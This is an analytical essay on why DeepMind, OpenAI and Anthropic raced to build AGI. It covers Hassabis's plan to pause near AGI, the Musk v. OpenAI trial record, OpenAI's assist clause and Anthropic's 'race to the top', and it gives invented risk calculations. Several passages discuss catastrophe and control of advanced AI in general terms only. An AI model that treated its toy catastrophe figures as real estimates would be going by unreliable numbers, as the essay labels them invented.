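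Legg has said he began to take AGI seriously after reading Ray Kurzweil's *The Age of Spiritual Machines*, which extrapolated the growth of computing power. In his 2008 doctoral thesis, *Machine Super Intelligence*, he warned that a superintelligent machine would come close to absolute power. In a 2011 interview on LessWrong, he gave human-level AI a 50% chance of arriving by 2028 and called AI his number one risk for the century, just ahead of an engineered pathogen. He put the chance of disaster from badly made AI at "maybe 5%, maybe 50%", and thought nobody had a good estimate. By then he had been trying to build AGI at DeepMind for about a year. His 2008 reply to Yudkowsky explains why. In it, he argued that safety work without a concrete design would probably miss something important.

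Hassabis had been a chess prodigy and a video-game designer before he took a doctorate in neuroscience, and his stated motive was mainly scientific. In *AI as the Ultimate Tool for Science* (Hassabis and Manyika, 2026), he wonders what an ordinary computer can and can't model, because the answer might reveal something about the nature of reality. He also wanted to matter. According to tianpan.co's 2026 summary of Mallaby's book, he read *Ender's Game*, a novel about a boy genius who has to take responsibility for humanity's survival, and felt that somebody had written a book about him. Geoffrey Hinton called him the most competitive person he had ever met, according to millicosm's *Book Review*.

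A *Book review* on LessWrong describes a tension between Hassabis the pure scientist and Hassabis the would-be Ender, which Mallaby leaves unresolved. A plan that required DeepMind to be first suited someone who expected to play the decisive part very well, whereas a scientist who only wanted to understand the universe could have been content to read about someone else's AGI. Much of this portrait comes from Hassabis himself, who talked with Mallaby for more than thirty hours, according to CFR, the think tank where Mallaby works. Legg's early writings are better evidence because he published them before Google's money arrived.

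DeepMind's first investors came from the circle around Yudkowsky's institute. Hassabis and Legg both spoke at its Singularity Summit in August 2010 and used it to meet Peter Thiel, a technology investor who had helped fund the institute. Thiel's fund put in about $2 million. Jaan Tallinn, a founding engineer of Skype who worried about AI risk, and Elon Musk also invested. So the institute, which had stopped building its own AI, helped another developer raise its first money. Few investors in 2010 would have funded a company with no product and a goal that most experts thought hopeless, though DeepMind might have found other backers.

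### A lead to spend on safety

Hassabis described the last stage of the plan in a 2022 episode of DeepMind's podcast, several months before ChatGPT was released. As the systems approached a dangerous level, he thought it might be best to stop improving their performance and analyse them in minute detail, perhaps even proving mathematically what they could and couldn't do. He wanted the world's best scientists and mathematicians to help, and had already raised the idea with Terence Tao. According to VandeHei's summary of Roose's account, Hassabis expected a laboratory governed by scientists and world leaders to develop AI and show it to the public only after solving the big problems.

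Bostrom's scenario gives a rough idea of what such a pause could achieve. Suppose AGI arrives with a 20% risk of catastrophe, and safety then improves at the rates he assumed, very quickly for about four months and then more slowly.

| Length of the pause | Risk at launch |
|---|---|
| None | 20% |
| 1 month | 18.1% |
| 3 months | 14.8% |
| 1 year | 11.4% |
| 2 years | 10.1% |

A year's lead would therefore provide most of the benefit, if those rates are even roughly right. But the developer would also have to keep its work secret, or rivals would copy it and catch up. Other capable people would have to trust the developer enough not to start a competing project, and the developer's owner would have to hold off selling a finished and enormously valuable system.

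If each of these four conditions had an independent 70% chance of holding, all four would hold only 24% of the time. If the developer paused for a year in those cases and not at all in the rest, the average risk at launch would be 17.9%, about two points lower than with no plan. Rushing to get ahead could easily cancel that gain. If it left less time for safety research beforehand and so raised the starting risk from 20% to more than 22.3%, the plan would do net harm. The conditions are not independent, since a developer ten years ahead can survive a few leaks. The plan's chances may therefore be better than 24%, but they are still much lower than the chance of any one condition holding.

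### The lead, the secrecy and the trust

DeepMind probably had a lead for a while. In 2016 its program AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best Go players, about a decade before many experts had expected it. But its lead was in systems that learn by playing games, and Hassabis doubted that scaling up language models would lead to AGI. When OpenAI showed how far scaling could go, DeepMind had to follow. In September 2026 Artificial Analysis ranked Google seventh among developers, so DeepMind no longer had a lead.

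Secrecy was difficult from the start because the founders had to tell investors their plans. DeepMind also published many of its methods, which is normal in science and was necessary to recruit scientists. It later became more secretive, but for a different reason. In April 2025 the *Financial Times* reported that DeepMind was delaying papers on generative AI, in some cases for six months, to protect its competitive position. By then Google had several rivals at its own level, so DeepMind was not protecting a long lead.

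The people who knew DeepMind best lost trust in it soonest. Musk hosted a meeting of its ethics board at his company SpaceX in 2015, but by the end of that year he had co-founded OpenAI, partly because he feared what Hassabis might do with AGI. Plans that rely on one careful leader have a general weakness, because the founders give others more reason to stop them the more convincingly they argue that whoever gets to AGI first will have enormous power.

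The single group of scientists did not stay together either. Suleyman now runs AI at Microsoft, and John Jumper, who shared the Nobel Prize with Hassabis for AlphaFold, has gone to Anthropic. Both left with years of knowledge about how DeepMind works.

### The agreement with Google

Google bought DeepMind in 2014, and Hassabis has said that the sale let him spend his time on research instead of raising money. The founders asked for two conditions, that Google not use their technology for military purposes and that an ethics board oversee it. Hal Hodson reported in *1843* magazine in 2019 that a separate agreement, signed before the sale, gave the board control of any AGI that DeepMind built. On paper this was a large concession, because Google might not be allowed to control a product it was paying for.

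The board had little visible effect. Google never published a list of its members, so outsiders could not tell who would make the decision or whether they were independent. The founders apparently thought the agreement was not enough, because they spent years negotiating for more autonomy. According to a 2021 report by Parmy Olson in the *Wall Street Journal*, one of their proposals was a legal structure used by nonprofit groups, because they believed no single company should control such a powerful technology. Google ended the talks, and Hassabis told staff in April 2021. Oversight of DeepMind's work went to a council made up mostly of Google executives.

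The long negotiation is fairly good evidence that the founders meant what they said about control. They risked a quarrel with an owner that was covering losses of hundreds of millions of pounds a year, and they had little to gain financially. It is also evidence that they could not bind Google to their wishes. They needed Google's money to stay ahead, and the more they depended on it, the less they could threaten to leave. TBPN Digest's *Sebastian Mallaby on 'The Infinity Machine'* (2026) mentions a secret hedge fund that Hassabis built inside DeepMind to beat the investor Jim Simons. Trading profits could have made DeepMind less dependent on Google, although wanting to beat Simons seems to reflect Hassabis's competitive side more than his scientific one.

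Two other promises did not last. In 2016 DeepMind promised British hospital patients that it would never connect their records to Google's products or services, and it appointed independent reviewers for its health work. Two years later it announced that its health team would move to Google, and the review panel was dissolved soon afterwards. In 2018 Google extended the ban on military work to the whole company, promising not to build AI for weapons. It dropped that promise in February 2025. Hassabis co-wrote the post announcing the change, which argued that democracies should lead in AI. He may have changed his mind as the world changed, but a condition gives outsiders little protection if its own author can be persuaded to drop it.

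### ChatGPT and the merger

For about nine years, Google patiently paid for DeepMind research that had no obvious product, and in 2019 it wrote off £1.1 billion of DeepMind's debt. That patience ended because ChatGPT threatened Google's search business. According to Mallaby, Hassabis saw this as war. In April 2023 Google merged DeepMind with Google Brain, its other main AI laboratory, and put Hassabis in charge of both.

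After the merger, Hassabis organised researchers into "strike teams", an approach he knew from making video games, and moved them from their own projects to shared code with a defined goal. TBPN Digest credits this with helping Gemini, Google's main family of models, overtake OpenAI's models on benchmarks within two and a half years. In a 2025 Taipei Times column, Olson pointed out that DeepMind's website had meanwhile replaced material on health research and new sources of energy with material on Gemini.

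In August 2026 Hassabis stepped down as DeepMind's chief executive. *Demis Hassabis steps down from Google DeepMind CEO role* (Nolan, 2026) reports that he became DeepMind's chairman and chief scientist of its parent company, Alphabet, with more time for AGI strategy and drug discovery. Koray Kavukcuoglu took over daily operations, including Gemini, and reports to Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai. Gemini 3.5 Pro was months late at the time. Hassabis, who had wanted scientists to decide when to stop, therefore no longer manages the models that might have to be stopped, although he presumably still has influence.

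Jeff Dean, who had led Google Brain before the merger, left the same week to co-found a company that will automate research. He said working outside a public company leaves room for decisions that are not purely in the company's financial interest. A pause before launching AGI would be a very expensive decision of that kind, though Dean was not talking about safety in particular.

### What AlphaFold shows about the motive

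AlphaFold is the best evidence that the founders' scientific aims changed what DeepMind built. A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a shape, and the shape largely determines what the protein does. Finding one shape by experiment could take years. AlphaFold compares a protein's sequence with related sequences from other organisms to find amino acids that tend to change together, since these are often close to each other in the folded protein. It then uses this information to predict the position of every atom. In a 2020 contest on proteins whose shapes had not yet been published, many of its predictions were about as accurate as experiments. By 2022 DeepMind had released predicted shapes for about 200 million proteins for free.

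A company interested only in advertising or chatbots would have had little reason to start this project. Meta also had a team predicting protein structures, using a language model, but disbanded it in 2023, while Google kept AlphaFold going through the same commercial panic. This difference is what one would expect if Hassabis's motives mattered, although two companies are a small sample and the great prestige Google gained could also explain it.

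Commercial interests did later limit access to AlphaFold. In 2021 Alphabet set up Isomorphic Labs, headed by Hassabis, to turn the research into drugs. When DeepMind and Isomorphic published AlphaFold 3 in May 2024, they withheld the code and restricted the free version so that it could not compete with Isomorphic's drug work. After more than a thousand scientists protested, the companies released the code for non-commercial use, six months after publication. *From "Three to Five Years" to "Two to Three Years"* (The Paper 澎湃新闻, 2026) reports that Isomorphic raised $2.1 billion in May 2026 and plans its first human trial by the end of the year. Selling drugs is compatible with wanting to cure people, and a free database could not pay for expensive clinical trials.

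AlphaFold also weakens the argument that curing disease requires AGI. It does one job, has no goals of its own and is unlikely to escape human control. Hassabis seems to take this point seriously. He told the *Guardian* in 2025 that, if he'd had his way, AI would have stayed in the laboratory for longer and produced more things like AlphaFold, perhaps even a cure for cancer. But he also wanted AGI for its own sake. He told the *Wall Street Journal* in October 2026 that one of the first things he would do with it is work on the next level of physics, which a protein model can't help with.

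His motives thus clearly affected which scientific projects DeepMind took on. They had much less effect on the pace of its general models, whose main changes of direction followed OpenAI's successes. The risk of AGI arriving too early depends mostly on those models.

### Slowing down together

Hassabis now wants governments and companies to arrange the pause that DeepMind can no longer take alone. In *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*, published in July 2026, he wrote that developers were "locked in an extremely intense, multilayered commercial and geopolitical race" and were not giving themselves enough time to make AI safe. He proposed an American standards body, funded mostly by the industry and modelled on FINRA, which regulates stockbrokers under government supervision. At first, developers would voluntarily submit their most advanced models for testing up to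 30 days before release. Once the tests had proved reliable, a model would have to pass them before anyone could deploy it in the United States. If the danger became serious enough, the body could also coordinate a slowdown among the leading developers.

This plan improves on the old one because it needs neither a large lead nor secrecy, but it requires much more trust, and soon. Hassabis told Axios that he wanted the body working before the end of the year (*Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog*, 2026). He also warned that within 18 months openly available models might have dangerous biological and nuclear capabilities that no government could control. In September he supported Amodei's plan for a coordinated slowdown, saying that the details needed refining but the "direction is correct" (Hindustan Times, *After Musk and Altman, Google DeepMind founder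 backs Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei*, 2026). Mark Zuckerberg of Meta opposed a coordinated slowdown (ABC News, *Divisions emerge in the tech industry*, 2026), so the leading companies were not all willing.

His support is consistent with what he said in 2022 about a pause, which suggests he is sincere. But it is weaker evidence than if Google had been ahead. Google was behind Anthropic and OpenAI when he endorsed Amodei's plan, and a company that is behind may lose little from a slowdown, or even gain time to catch up. A promise by Google to hold back a finished model while a rival sold its own would be much better evidence.

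His forecasts are also in some tension with his caution about new laws. In April 2026 he thought AGI was very likely within five years, and by October he expected it in two or three. In the October interview, The Paper reports, he said that rushing to legislate before anyone understands the technology well enough would almost certainly produce the wrong rules, which would be worse than none. His standards body partly reduces this tension, since it could update its tests every few months without a new law. But if AGI is two years away, waiting to understand it first may mean having no binding rules when it arrives.

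On December 1, Hassabis backed a call by the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, for humans to keep control of AI. *Google DeepMind's Hassabis Backs the British Prime Minister* (ITHome [IT之家], 2026) reports that he called human oversight and regularly updated safety standards essential and said he looked forward to working with governments. He supports a slowdown if others join, but he has not said that Google should stop if they refuse.

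## OpenAI: founded to stop a rival from getting there first

Elon Musk founded OpenAI in December 2015 with Sam Altman, Greg Brockman, Ilya Sutskever and others, largely to keep Google from controlling AGI. The evidence about their motives is unusually good because Musk later sued Altman, Brockman and the company, accusing them of turning a charity into a business. The case, which went to trial in April 2026, made public years of emails and text messages and parts of Brockman's private diary. Both sides published the passages that helped them, so some of the best-known lines look different in context.

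### "Someone other than Google"

Being first was part of Altman's plan for OpenAI from the start. On May 25, 2015, he emailed Musk that he thought the answer to whether anyone could stop humanity from developing AI was "almost definitely not". In that case, he wrote, "it would be good for someone other than Google to do it first". He proposed a Manhattan Project for AI whose technology would belong to the world through a nonprofit. A month later he described the mission as creating the first general AI and using it to empower individuals, with safety as a "first-class requirement".

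Musk traces OpenAI to a quarrel with Google co-founder Larry Page. In his account, quoted in Aaj News' *Key takeaways from Musk's testimony at OpenAI trial*, Musk asked what would happen if AI wiped out all humans, and Page said that would be fine as long as AI survived. Page then called him a "specieist", which Roytburg (2026), in *Elon Musk accuses Google co-founder of loving robots as much as people*, explains as someone who favours humans over the digital life-forms of the future. Musk told the jury that OpenAI exists because of that insult. He had an interest in telling the story this way, since he was accusing OpenAI of abandoning its original purpose. His biographer Walter Isaacson dates the quarrel to 2013, two years before Altman's email.

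The fear seems to have been real. In February 2016 Musk told Brockman that DeepMind was causing him "extreme mental stress", and that its victory would be "really bad news with their one mind to rule the world philosophy." He was arguing for higher salaries, so he had some reason to exaggerate, but he was not writing for the public. He later told the jury that in 2015 Google had all the money, computers and talent for AI, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026).

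The founders were competitive despite their idealism. Musk wanted to announce $1 billion in funding, not $100 million, so that OpenAI would not sound "hopeless relative to what Google or Facebook are spending". On the day of the announcement, Altman heard that DeepMind was about to make large counteroffers to his new staff. The next day OpenAI, which had not yet published any research, raised their salaries by $100,000.

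The founders were also less committed to openness than the company's name suggests. Musk testified that the opposite of Google would be an open-source nonprofit. But in January 2016, after a correspondent warned Musk that publishing everything could make AI more dangerous, Sutskever told the other founders that it was "totally OK to not share the science" as they got closer to AGI. He wrote that sharing was right for the time being, partly because it helped with recruitment. Musk replied, "Yup". Before the launch, Musk had also questioned the nonprofit structure, saying in an email published by OpenAI (2024) that an ordinary company with a parallel nonprofit would probably be better.

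Ideals explain the founding better than money does, because the founders feared what Google's AGI might do to everybody else. But they could have acted on that fear without entering the race, by turning to government or by only funding safety research. Axios' *Musk casts himself as AI's good guy in testimony vs. OpenAI* (2026) reports Musk's claim that he met President Obama in 2015 to explain the danger, and Altman promised in his first email to support regulation. The founders chose to build AGI themselves because they assumed somebody would build it anyway, but Altman gave no argument for that assumption in his email.

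### The fight over control

By the summer of 2017 the founders thought they needed far more computing power. Sutskever estimated that Google Brain had about 100,000 graphics chips, while OpenAI had 600. He wanted 5,000 as soon as possible and thought AGI would ultimately take less than $10 billion in hardware, which was still far more than the founders expected to raise in donations. Musk forwarded an article about China's plans to lead the world in AI, calling it "another reason to change course". The founders agreed to set up a for-profit company but disagreed about who would run it.

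Musk wanted to be chief executive and own 50% to 60% of the shares. OpenAI reports that he said he did not care about the shares personally but needed $80 billion for a city on Mars. It also quotes his demand to "unequivocally have initial control of the company". In the original email, he added that this would "change quickly". He would appoint four directors and the other founders would hold three seats, but the board would grow to perhaps 16, leaving him with a quarter of the votes.

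The offer was weaker than it sounded because adding a director required the agreement of all but one of the existing directors. Musk's four appointees could have blocked every new member and kept their four-to-three majority indefinitely.

Sutskever and Brockman nearly accepted, but on September 20 they sent Musk and Altman an email titled "Honest Thoughts", admitting they had been afraid to raise their concerns. They reminded Musk that he feared Hassabis could create an "AGI dictatorship", and said it made no sense to build a company in which "you could become a dictator if you chose to". They told Altman they did not understand why he wanted to be chief executive, and asked, "Is AGI truly your primary motivation?" They also admitted they had not challenged Musk's control earlier because they were thinking about their own financial return.

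Musk replied the same day, "Guys, I've had enough." He said he would stop funding OpenAI unless they committed to staying with it as a nonprofit. Otherwise, he said, he would be a fool paying for their startup.

The "Honest Thoughts" email is the best evidence in the record that ideals changed what somebody did. The senders risked losing their largest donor, and they offered to give up their shares and make themselves easy to fire if that would keep him. They stood to lose a lot of money, since one proposed split would have given each of them 11% of the company, according to Local News Matters.

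Brockman was also thinking about his own fortune. In his diary he asked, "Financially, what will take me to $1B?", and added that accepting Musk's terms would "nuke" both their ability to choose and "the economics". *Musk vs. Altman* (Roytburg, 2026) dates the entry to September 2017, while Local News Matters dates the line about the billion dollars to August. Either date is close to when he and Sutskever were worrying about a dictatorship, and rejecting Musk's terms protected Brockman's financial prospects as well as guarding against that danger.

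Another passage, from November 6, became central to the lawsuit. Brockman wrote that he "cannot say that we are committed to the non-profit", because if they became a "b-corp" three months later "then it was a lie". (The founders used "b-corp" to mean a for-profit company with a public purpose.) Musk's lawyers presented this as evidence of a secret plan. OpenAI's *The truth Elon left out* (2026) prints more of the entry and argues that Brockman was explaining why he should not agree to Musk's conditions, which he never accepted.

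The longer text supports OpenAI on that point, since Brockman was trying to avoid telling a lie, but it does not clear him completely. In the same entry, he wrote of Musk that "the true answer is that we want him out", and predicted that Musk would be able to say, correctly, that they were not honest with him in the end. He also called converting the nonprofit without Musk "pretty morally bankrupt". OpenAI set up its for-profit arm 16 months later, after Musk had left.

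The break was more about control than about money or ideals. All four men had accepted a for-profit company, but they fell out over who would run it. Ideals still made the quarrel over board seats harder to settle, because both sides believed that whoever ran the company might one day control AGI.

### Musk leaves and Microsoft pays

Musk next proposed folding OpenAI into Tesla, his car company. In January 2018 he wrote that OpenAI was "on a path of certain failure relative to Google". He left the board in February, saying he would pursue AGI at Tesla. In December he put OpenAI's chance of being relevant next to DeepMind at "0%. Not 1%." without dramatic changes. He thought it needed billions of dollars a year.

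If Musk believed his forecast, leaving OpenAI was consistent with wanting a counterweight to Google, since he thought Tesla had a better chance. Money is a poor explanation, because he later turned down shares in OpenAI's for-profit arm. But he wanted to control the counterweight himself, first by running OpenAI and then by absorbing it. In 2023 he started xAI. According to Axios, he argued at the trial that people had to keep AI away from anyone trying to make money from it, and later acknowledged that xAI was a for-profit company. A desire for control again explains his actions best, followed closely by rivalry.

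OpenAI set up a "capped-profit" company in March 2019, owned partly by investors and governed by the nonprofit. The company limited how much investors could earn, and Altman later told Musk that the board could cancel all the shares if safety required it. In July 2019 OpenAI said that it needed capital for computing power, and that building a product to pay for it "would mean changing our focus" (reproduced in Willison, 2026). It planned instead to license some of its technology to Microsoft. Microsoft invested a total of $13 billion between 2019 and 2023, according to Michigan Public's *Jury dismisses all claims in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI* (2026).

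The explanation is believable because Sutskever had been saying the same thing privately for two years, and Musk had agreed. But OpenAI needed billions only because it meant to stay ahead. Sutskever's 2017 plan called for the best AI results in the world every year and "an overwhelming hardware advantage". A group that studied safety without trying to lead would have needed much less. Rivalry explains the deal better than greed does, though the deal made some of the people involved extremely rich. AP's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026) puts Brockman's stake at about $30 billion.

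The deal also undermined one of the reasons for founding OpenAI. In December 2018 Altman told Musk he was working on moving OpenAI's computing from Google to Microsoft, so OpenAI was already renting computers from the company it had been set up to oppose. It then became dependent on Microsoft. Fortune (2023) described the terms of Microsoft's 2023 investment as effectively handing over control of OpenAI until Microsoft had earned back its capital and more. One safeguard was a clause ending Microsoft's commercial rights to the technology once OpenAI reached AGI, but Willison found that this clause appeared to lapse in April 2026.

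### ChatGPT and the removal of Altman

OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. Altman said in *Does Sam Altman Know What He's Creating?*, a 2023 profile in *The Atlantic*, that he had no regrets about the release and considered it a great public service. In *Our principles*, Altman (2026) explains the reasoning behind this approach, which OpenAI calls iterative deployment: society has to deal with each level of AI capability and work out how to live with it before the next one arrives. He now calls OpenAI's earlier worry about publishing GPT-2's parameters misplaced.

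A company that cared only about revenue would also have released ChatGPT, so the release is weak evidence for Altman's explanation. Competition may have affected the timing too. Kevin Roose reported in the *New York Times* in February 2023 that OpenAI's leaders had worried about a rival getting a chatbot out first. Each of these motives was a reason to release ChatGPT, and the private record from 2015 to 2018 can't show which of them led to the release.

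ChatGPT's effect on the race is clearer. Google merged its two AI laboratories within five months of the release, and Musk founded xAI in March 2023. Even if gradual release gives people more time to adapt to each model, it can leave them less time before AGI, because successful products attract investors and alarm competitors.

On November 17, 2023, OpenAI's board fired Altman, saying he was "not consistently candid" with it (Fortune, 2023). Sutskever, who had questioned Altman's motives in 2017, was one of the directors who fired him. Two others, Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley, testified in 2026 that there had been concerns about his truthfulness. Most of the staff threatened to follow Altman to Microsoft. He returned within days, and Toner and McCauley lost their seats.

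The directors were doing their job in trying to control Altman. They failed in large part because many employees had a financial stake in the company and Microsoft could offer them jobs. Loyalty to Altman presumably mattered too. Sutskever and Brockman had refused in 2017 to let Musk build a company that nobody could take away from him, but six years later the board could not make Altman's removal last, even though it had the legal power to remove him.

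### The promise to stop competing

Palazzolo reports in *OpenAI’s Board Approached Anthropic About Merger* that, while Altman was out, OpenAI's board approached Anthropic's Dario Amodei about merging the two companies. The trial confirmed that the companies had discussed it. In its April 2018 Charter, OpenAI had promised something very similar to merging with a rival.

OpenAI wrote in its Charter that it worried the last stage of AGI development would become a race with no time for adequate safety precautions. It said that if a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" came close to building AGI before it did, it would "stop competing with and start assisting this project". The details would depend on the case, but a typical trigger would be "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years".

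The reasoning was sound. Three months earlier Brockman had written to Musk that "It doesn't matter who wins if everyone dies", and that OpenAI was not willing to destroy the world in a close race. He wrote this under the heading "Moral high ground", which he called "our biggest tool", so he also saw the promise of restraint as useful. Suppose two developers are racing, and whichever finishes first has a 30% risk of causing a catastrophe because it hurried. If one joins the other and the combined project can take enough time to cut its risk to 20%, the total risk falls from 30% to 20%. If a third developer has a 40% chance of finishing first, with a 30% risk, the total falls only to 24%, and the combined project will be under pressure to hurry again.

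The trigger works worst in a close race. If "success" means building AGI before everyone else, the clause would apply when one developer was well ahead, but not when three were equally matched, because each would have at most a one-in-three chance. If "success" only means building AGI at all, several developers could qualify at once, including OpenAI, and the Charter does not say which should help which. OpenAI also decides for itself whether a rival's values and safety work are good enough.

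Microsoft's investment created another obstacle. According to Tech Brew, Amodei's notes show that he pushed for the clause while he worked at OpenAI, and made it his top safety demand during the 2019 negotiations. As the deal closed, he learned that Microsoft could veto any such merger. OpenAI's board might therefore have needed permission to honour the promise from Microsoft, which had billions at stake.

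There is no public sign that OpenAI has ever invoked the clause. The 2023 talks came closest, but they happened because the board had just fired its chief executive, and nobody involved appears to have said that Anthropic was about to build AGI. After ChatGPT's release, OpenAI still cited the clause as one feature of its structure that would discourage racing. *OpenAI just changed its principles. Here’s what’s changing* (Desmarais, 2026) points out that Altman's April 2026 principles do not repeat the clause. In them, OpenAI says only that it expects to need to collaborate at times with governments and "other AGI efforts" until they have solved serious safety problems.

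OpenAI has kept the Charter on its website, so it has not formally withdrawn its promise to help a careful rival that gets to AGI first. But in June OpenAI (2026) named the five new principles as the ones guiding its work. The promise has become more relevant, because Anthropic's models ranked ahead of OpenAI's by September 2026 and Hassabis now expects AGI within two or three years. OpenAI could say whether it still means to keep the promise and, if so, what evidence would persuade it to help.

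### What the court decided

On May 18, 2026, after three weeks of testimony and less than two hours of deliberation, the nine jurors unanimously found that Musk had sued too late. The law gave him three years to sue, and he filed in 2024, so the finding implies that he had known about the conduct he complained of for more than three years by then. The jury was only advisory, but Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers accepted its finding at once. According to Goldman (2026), *Jury rules against Elon Musk in $150 billion lawsuit against OpenAI*, the court dismissed the claims of breach of charitable trust and unjust enrichment "as untimely". It also dismissed the claim that Microsoft had helped OpenAI break its obligations.

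The jury did not rule on whether OpenAI had betrayed its mission, whether Musk's $38 million in donations had created a charitable trust, or whether Altman and Brockman had enriched themselves unjustly. Musk's lawyer said he would appeal.

Even a ruling on those questions would not have settled what motivated the founders. Sam Brunson, a law professor who spoke to Roytburg before the trial, said that donors generally can't sue a charity for changing course, and that a nonprofit may own a profitable subsidiary. So Musk could have lost on the law even if Altman had stopped caring about the mission years ago, or won over a broken promise about OpenAI's structure even if everyone who broke it sincerely thought that humanity would benefit.

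### Power or mission

Anthony Aguirre, who heads the Future of Life Institute, thinks the trial answered the question anyway. "Does anybody really believe that love of humanity is driving any of this?" he asks in Axios' *In Musk v. Altman trial, the entire AI industry lost*. He thinks the motive is power.

OpenAI maintains that the mission still governs the company, pointing out that the nonprofit controls the business and owns a share of it worth about $130 billion. It also argues that the founders rejected Musk because one man's control of AGI would have gone against the mission. Altman testified that they did not think any one person should control AGI, "no matter how good their intents are".

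The documents do not support the simplest version of Aguirre's view. People who wanted only power or money would have had little reason to write the "Honest Thoughts" email, and Brockman's diary, which nobody else was meant to read, shows him worrying about whether his plans were moral. But OpenAI's own answer, "ensuring that AGI benefits all of humanity", is so broad that its leaders could cite it for staying a nonprofit or for creating a company, and for publishing their research or for keeping it secret. The wording has also changed. Gioino (2026), in *OpenAI changed its mission statement 6 times in 9 years*, reports that the company eventually removed the word "safely".

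A better test is whether OpenAI's leaders ever gave up power because the mission required it. Rejecting Musk does not count, since it left them in charge. Taking Microsoft's money took away some of their independence, but it made their company much stronger. Helping a rival to finish first would be a sacrifice, so OpenAI's record on the assist clause is better evidence than another statement of principles. So far that record supports Aguirre's view, although OpenAI can reply that no rival has yet met the clause's conditions.

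### How the fear created a second racer

The founders' worry about Google was mostly idealistic. They did not want one company, or one man, to rule over everyone else. But the worry was about who would build AGI, so they tried to build it first. This kind of worry is known as enmity in race models. A developer who feels it has a reason to hurry even if the rival's AI would be perfectly safe in the technical sense.

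Whether founding a rival laboratory reduces the risk can depend on how accurately its founders judge the existing leader. Suppose, as an invented example, that they think the leader has a 50% chance of causing a disaster, including a dictatorship, and that their own chance is 20%. If they expect to be first 30% of the time, then by the earlier formula for a newcomer they will think entry worthwhile as long as it raises the leader's risk by less than about 13 points. But if the leader's true risk is only 25%, entry reduces the total risk only if the increase is less than about two points. An increase of five points would make the total risk 27%, compared with 25% if the new laboratory had never existed.

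Musk may have been too pessimistic about Google. He judged it largely by Page, but Hassabis ran DeepMind and wanted a long pause before anyone deployed AGI. Axios' *The death of AI idealism* describes Musk as obsessed with the danger that Hassabis and his employers would dominate the technology, while Hassabis was thinking more about curing disease. But Google did end negotiations over giving DeepMind more independence, so OpenAI's founders were right that Hassabis's good intentions might not constrain Google. Either way, OpenAI's entry helped remove the lead that Hassabis had hoped to use to make AGI safe.

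The same fear also kept dividing the people who shared it. Musk thought Hassabis might become a dictator, and two years later Sutskever and Brockman thought the same of Musk. Musk left to pursue AGI at Tesla and eventually founded xAI, and other OpenAI staff who distrusted its leaders left to found Anthropic. *The Clause That Can't Fire* (Herbst, 2026) argues that the laboratories race out of fear, nearly always of one another. Each founder could sincerely say that AGI was too dangerous to leave to the others, but each new company gave the others another competitor to keep up with.

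## Anthropic: curing disease, a "race to the top" and the call to slow down

Dario Amodei's top safety demand at OpenAI was the promise to help a careful rival. He left at the end of 2020 and founded Anthropic the next year because he feared a reckless race. In September 2026, when Anthropic's models ranked first, he called on the whole industry to slow down.

### Curing disease, and keeping AI out of worse hands

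Amodei started out as a biologist looking for better treatments for major diseases, including some that had affected his family. He writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that he moved to AI in 2014 because he thought it would eventually be the most effective way to speed up that work. His father died of a disease that became curable a few years later, and Amodei survived an early cancer that doctors could not have treated fifty years ago, according to the first *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026).

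*Machines of Loving Grace* (2024) describes how he hopes powerful AI could advance biology and neuroscience, reduce poverty and promote peace if people deal with the risks first. He still thinks AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years. Taken alone, this hope is a reason to hurry, as in Bostrom's calculation.

But Amodei has also put the chance of a very bad outcome at 25%, according to 凤凰网's *Anthropic创始人的“抽象”B面* (2026), a Chinese translation of a profile in The Information. He builds AI anyway partly because he thinks that refusing would leave it to authoritarian states. *AI and nationalism are a deadly combination*, a critique on the Effective Altruism Forum, points out that he fears a global totalitarian dictatorship, which is part of why he wants his company to help the United States. He also rejects the idea that building AI carries a fixed chance of disaster. If the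 risk depends on how developers train and test their systems, a careful developer can lower it.

Amodei has drawn a comparison with Leo Szilard, the physicist who conceived of the nuclear chain reaction. In 1939 Szilard helped persuade the American government to work on an atomic bomb because he feared that Germany would build one first, but Germany never came close. In 1945 he petitioned against dropping the bomb on Japan without warning, and the government dropped it anyway. Amodei estimates that China is rarely more than six to twelve months behind, which would make his rival much closer than Szilard's was. But Anthropic shares Szilard's other problem, which is that the people who start a project may not control how others use it.

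The profile reports that Amodei has also long worried about Sam Altman ending up in control of the most powerful AI, and that some staff joke about his "Sama derangement syndrome". Musk had a similar fear about Hassabis, and in both cases the fear led to a new company.

### How the "race to the top" should work

Amodei's answer to the charge that Anthropic only adds a competitor is what he calls a race to the top. It has three steps:

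1. A company near the frontier adopts a safety practice and still does well commercially.
2. Recruits, customers and journalists favour that company because of the practice, so its rivals start to lose by not having it.
3. The rivals adopt the practice, which makes their AI safer even if they finish first.

When a candidate joins Anthropic because of such a practice, Amodei asks them to tell the companies they turned down. He writes that after a few of these messages, the other companies nearly always become much more interested in the practice. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, likes this method, but in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026) he suggests that candidates may praise whatever practice they think Anthropic wants to hear about, giving other companies a false idea of what recruits value.

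The race to the top changes the earlier formula for a newcomer. Let *h* be the number of points by which the newcomer's entry raises its rivals' risk by making them hurry, and *d* the number of points by which the practices they copy lower it. Entry then reduces the total risk if

*h* < *d* + *p*(*r* − *c*)/(1 − *p*)

where, as before, *p* is the newcomer's chance of being first, *c* its own risk and *r* the rivals' risk without it. If the rivals copy practices worth five points, a newcomer with a 5% chance of being first can afford to raise their risk by about six points instead of one. For a small company, then, nearly all the benefit comes from being copied.

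Amodei admits that a leading company can push its rivals harder to improve, but that being ahead also speeds up the field. He adds in a footnote that the strategy works to some extent for a company that is behind. The table compares the two positions using invented numbers, with the company's own risk at 10% and its rivals' at 30% before it enters.

| Invented case | Chance of being first | Copied safety | Added haste | Total risk |
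|---|---|---|---|---|
| Company stays out | none | none | none | 30% |
| Company leads | 30% | 5 points | 10 points | 27.5% |
| Company follows close behind | 15% | 4 points | 4 points | 27% |

Following is slightly better than leading here, but leading would be better if the haste it causes added eight points instead of ten. Mowshowitz thinks even Anthropic's standards are "woefully inadequate", so copying them would achieve little. If the copied practices were worth only one point, the total risk with Anthropic leading would be 30.3%, slightly higher than if it had stayed out.

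### From holding Claude back to leading

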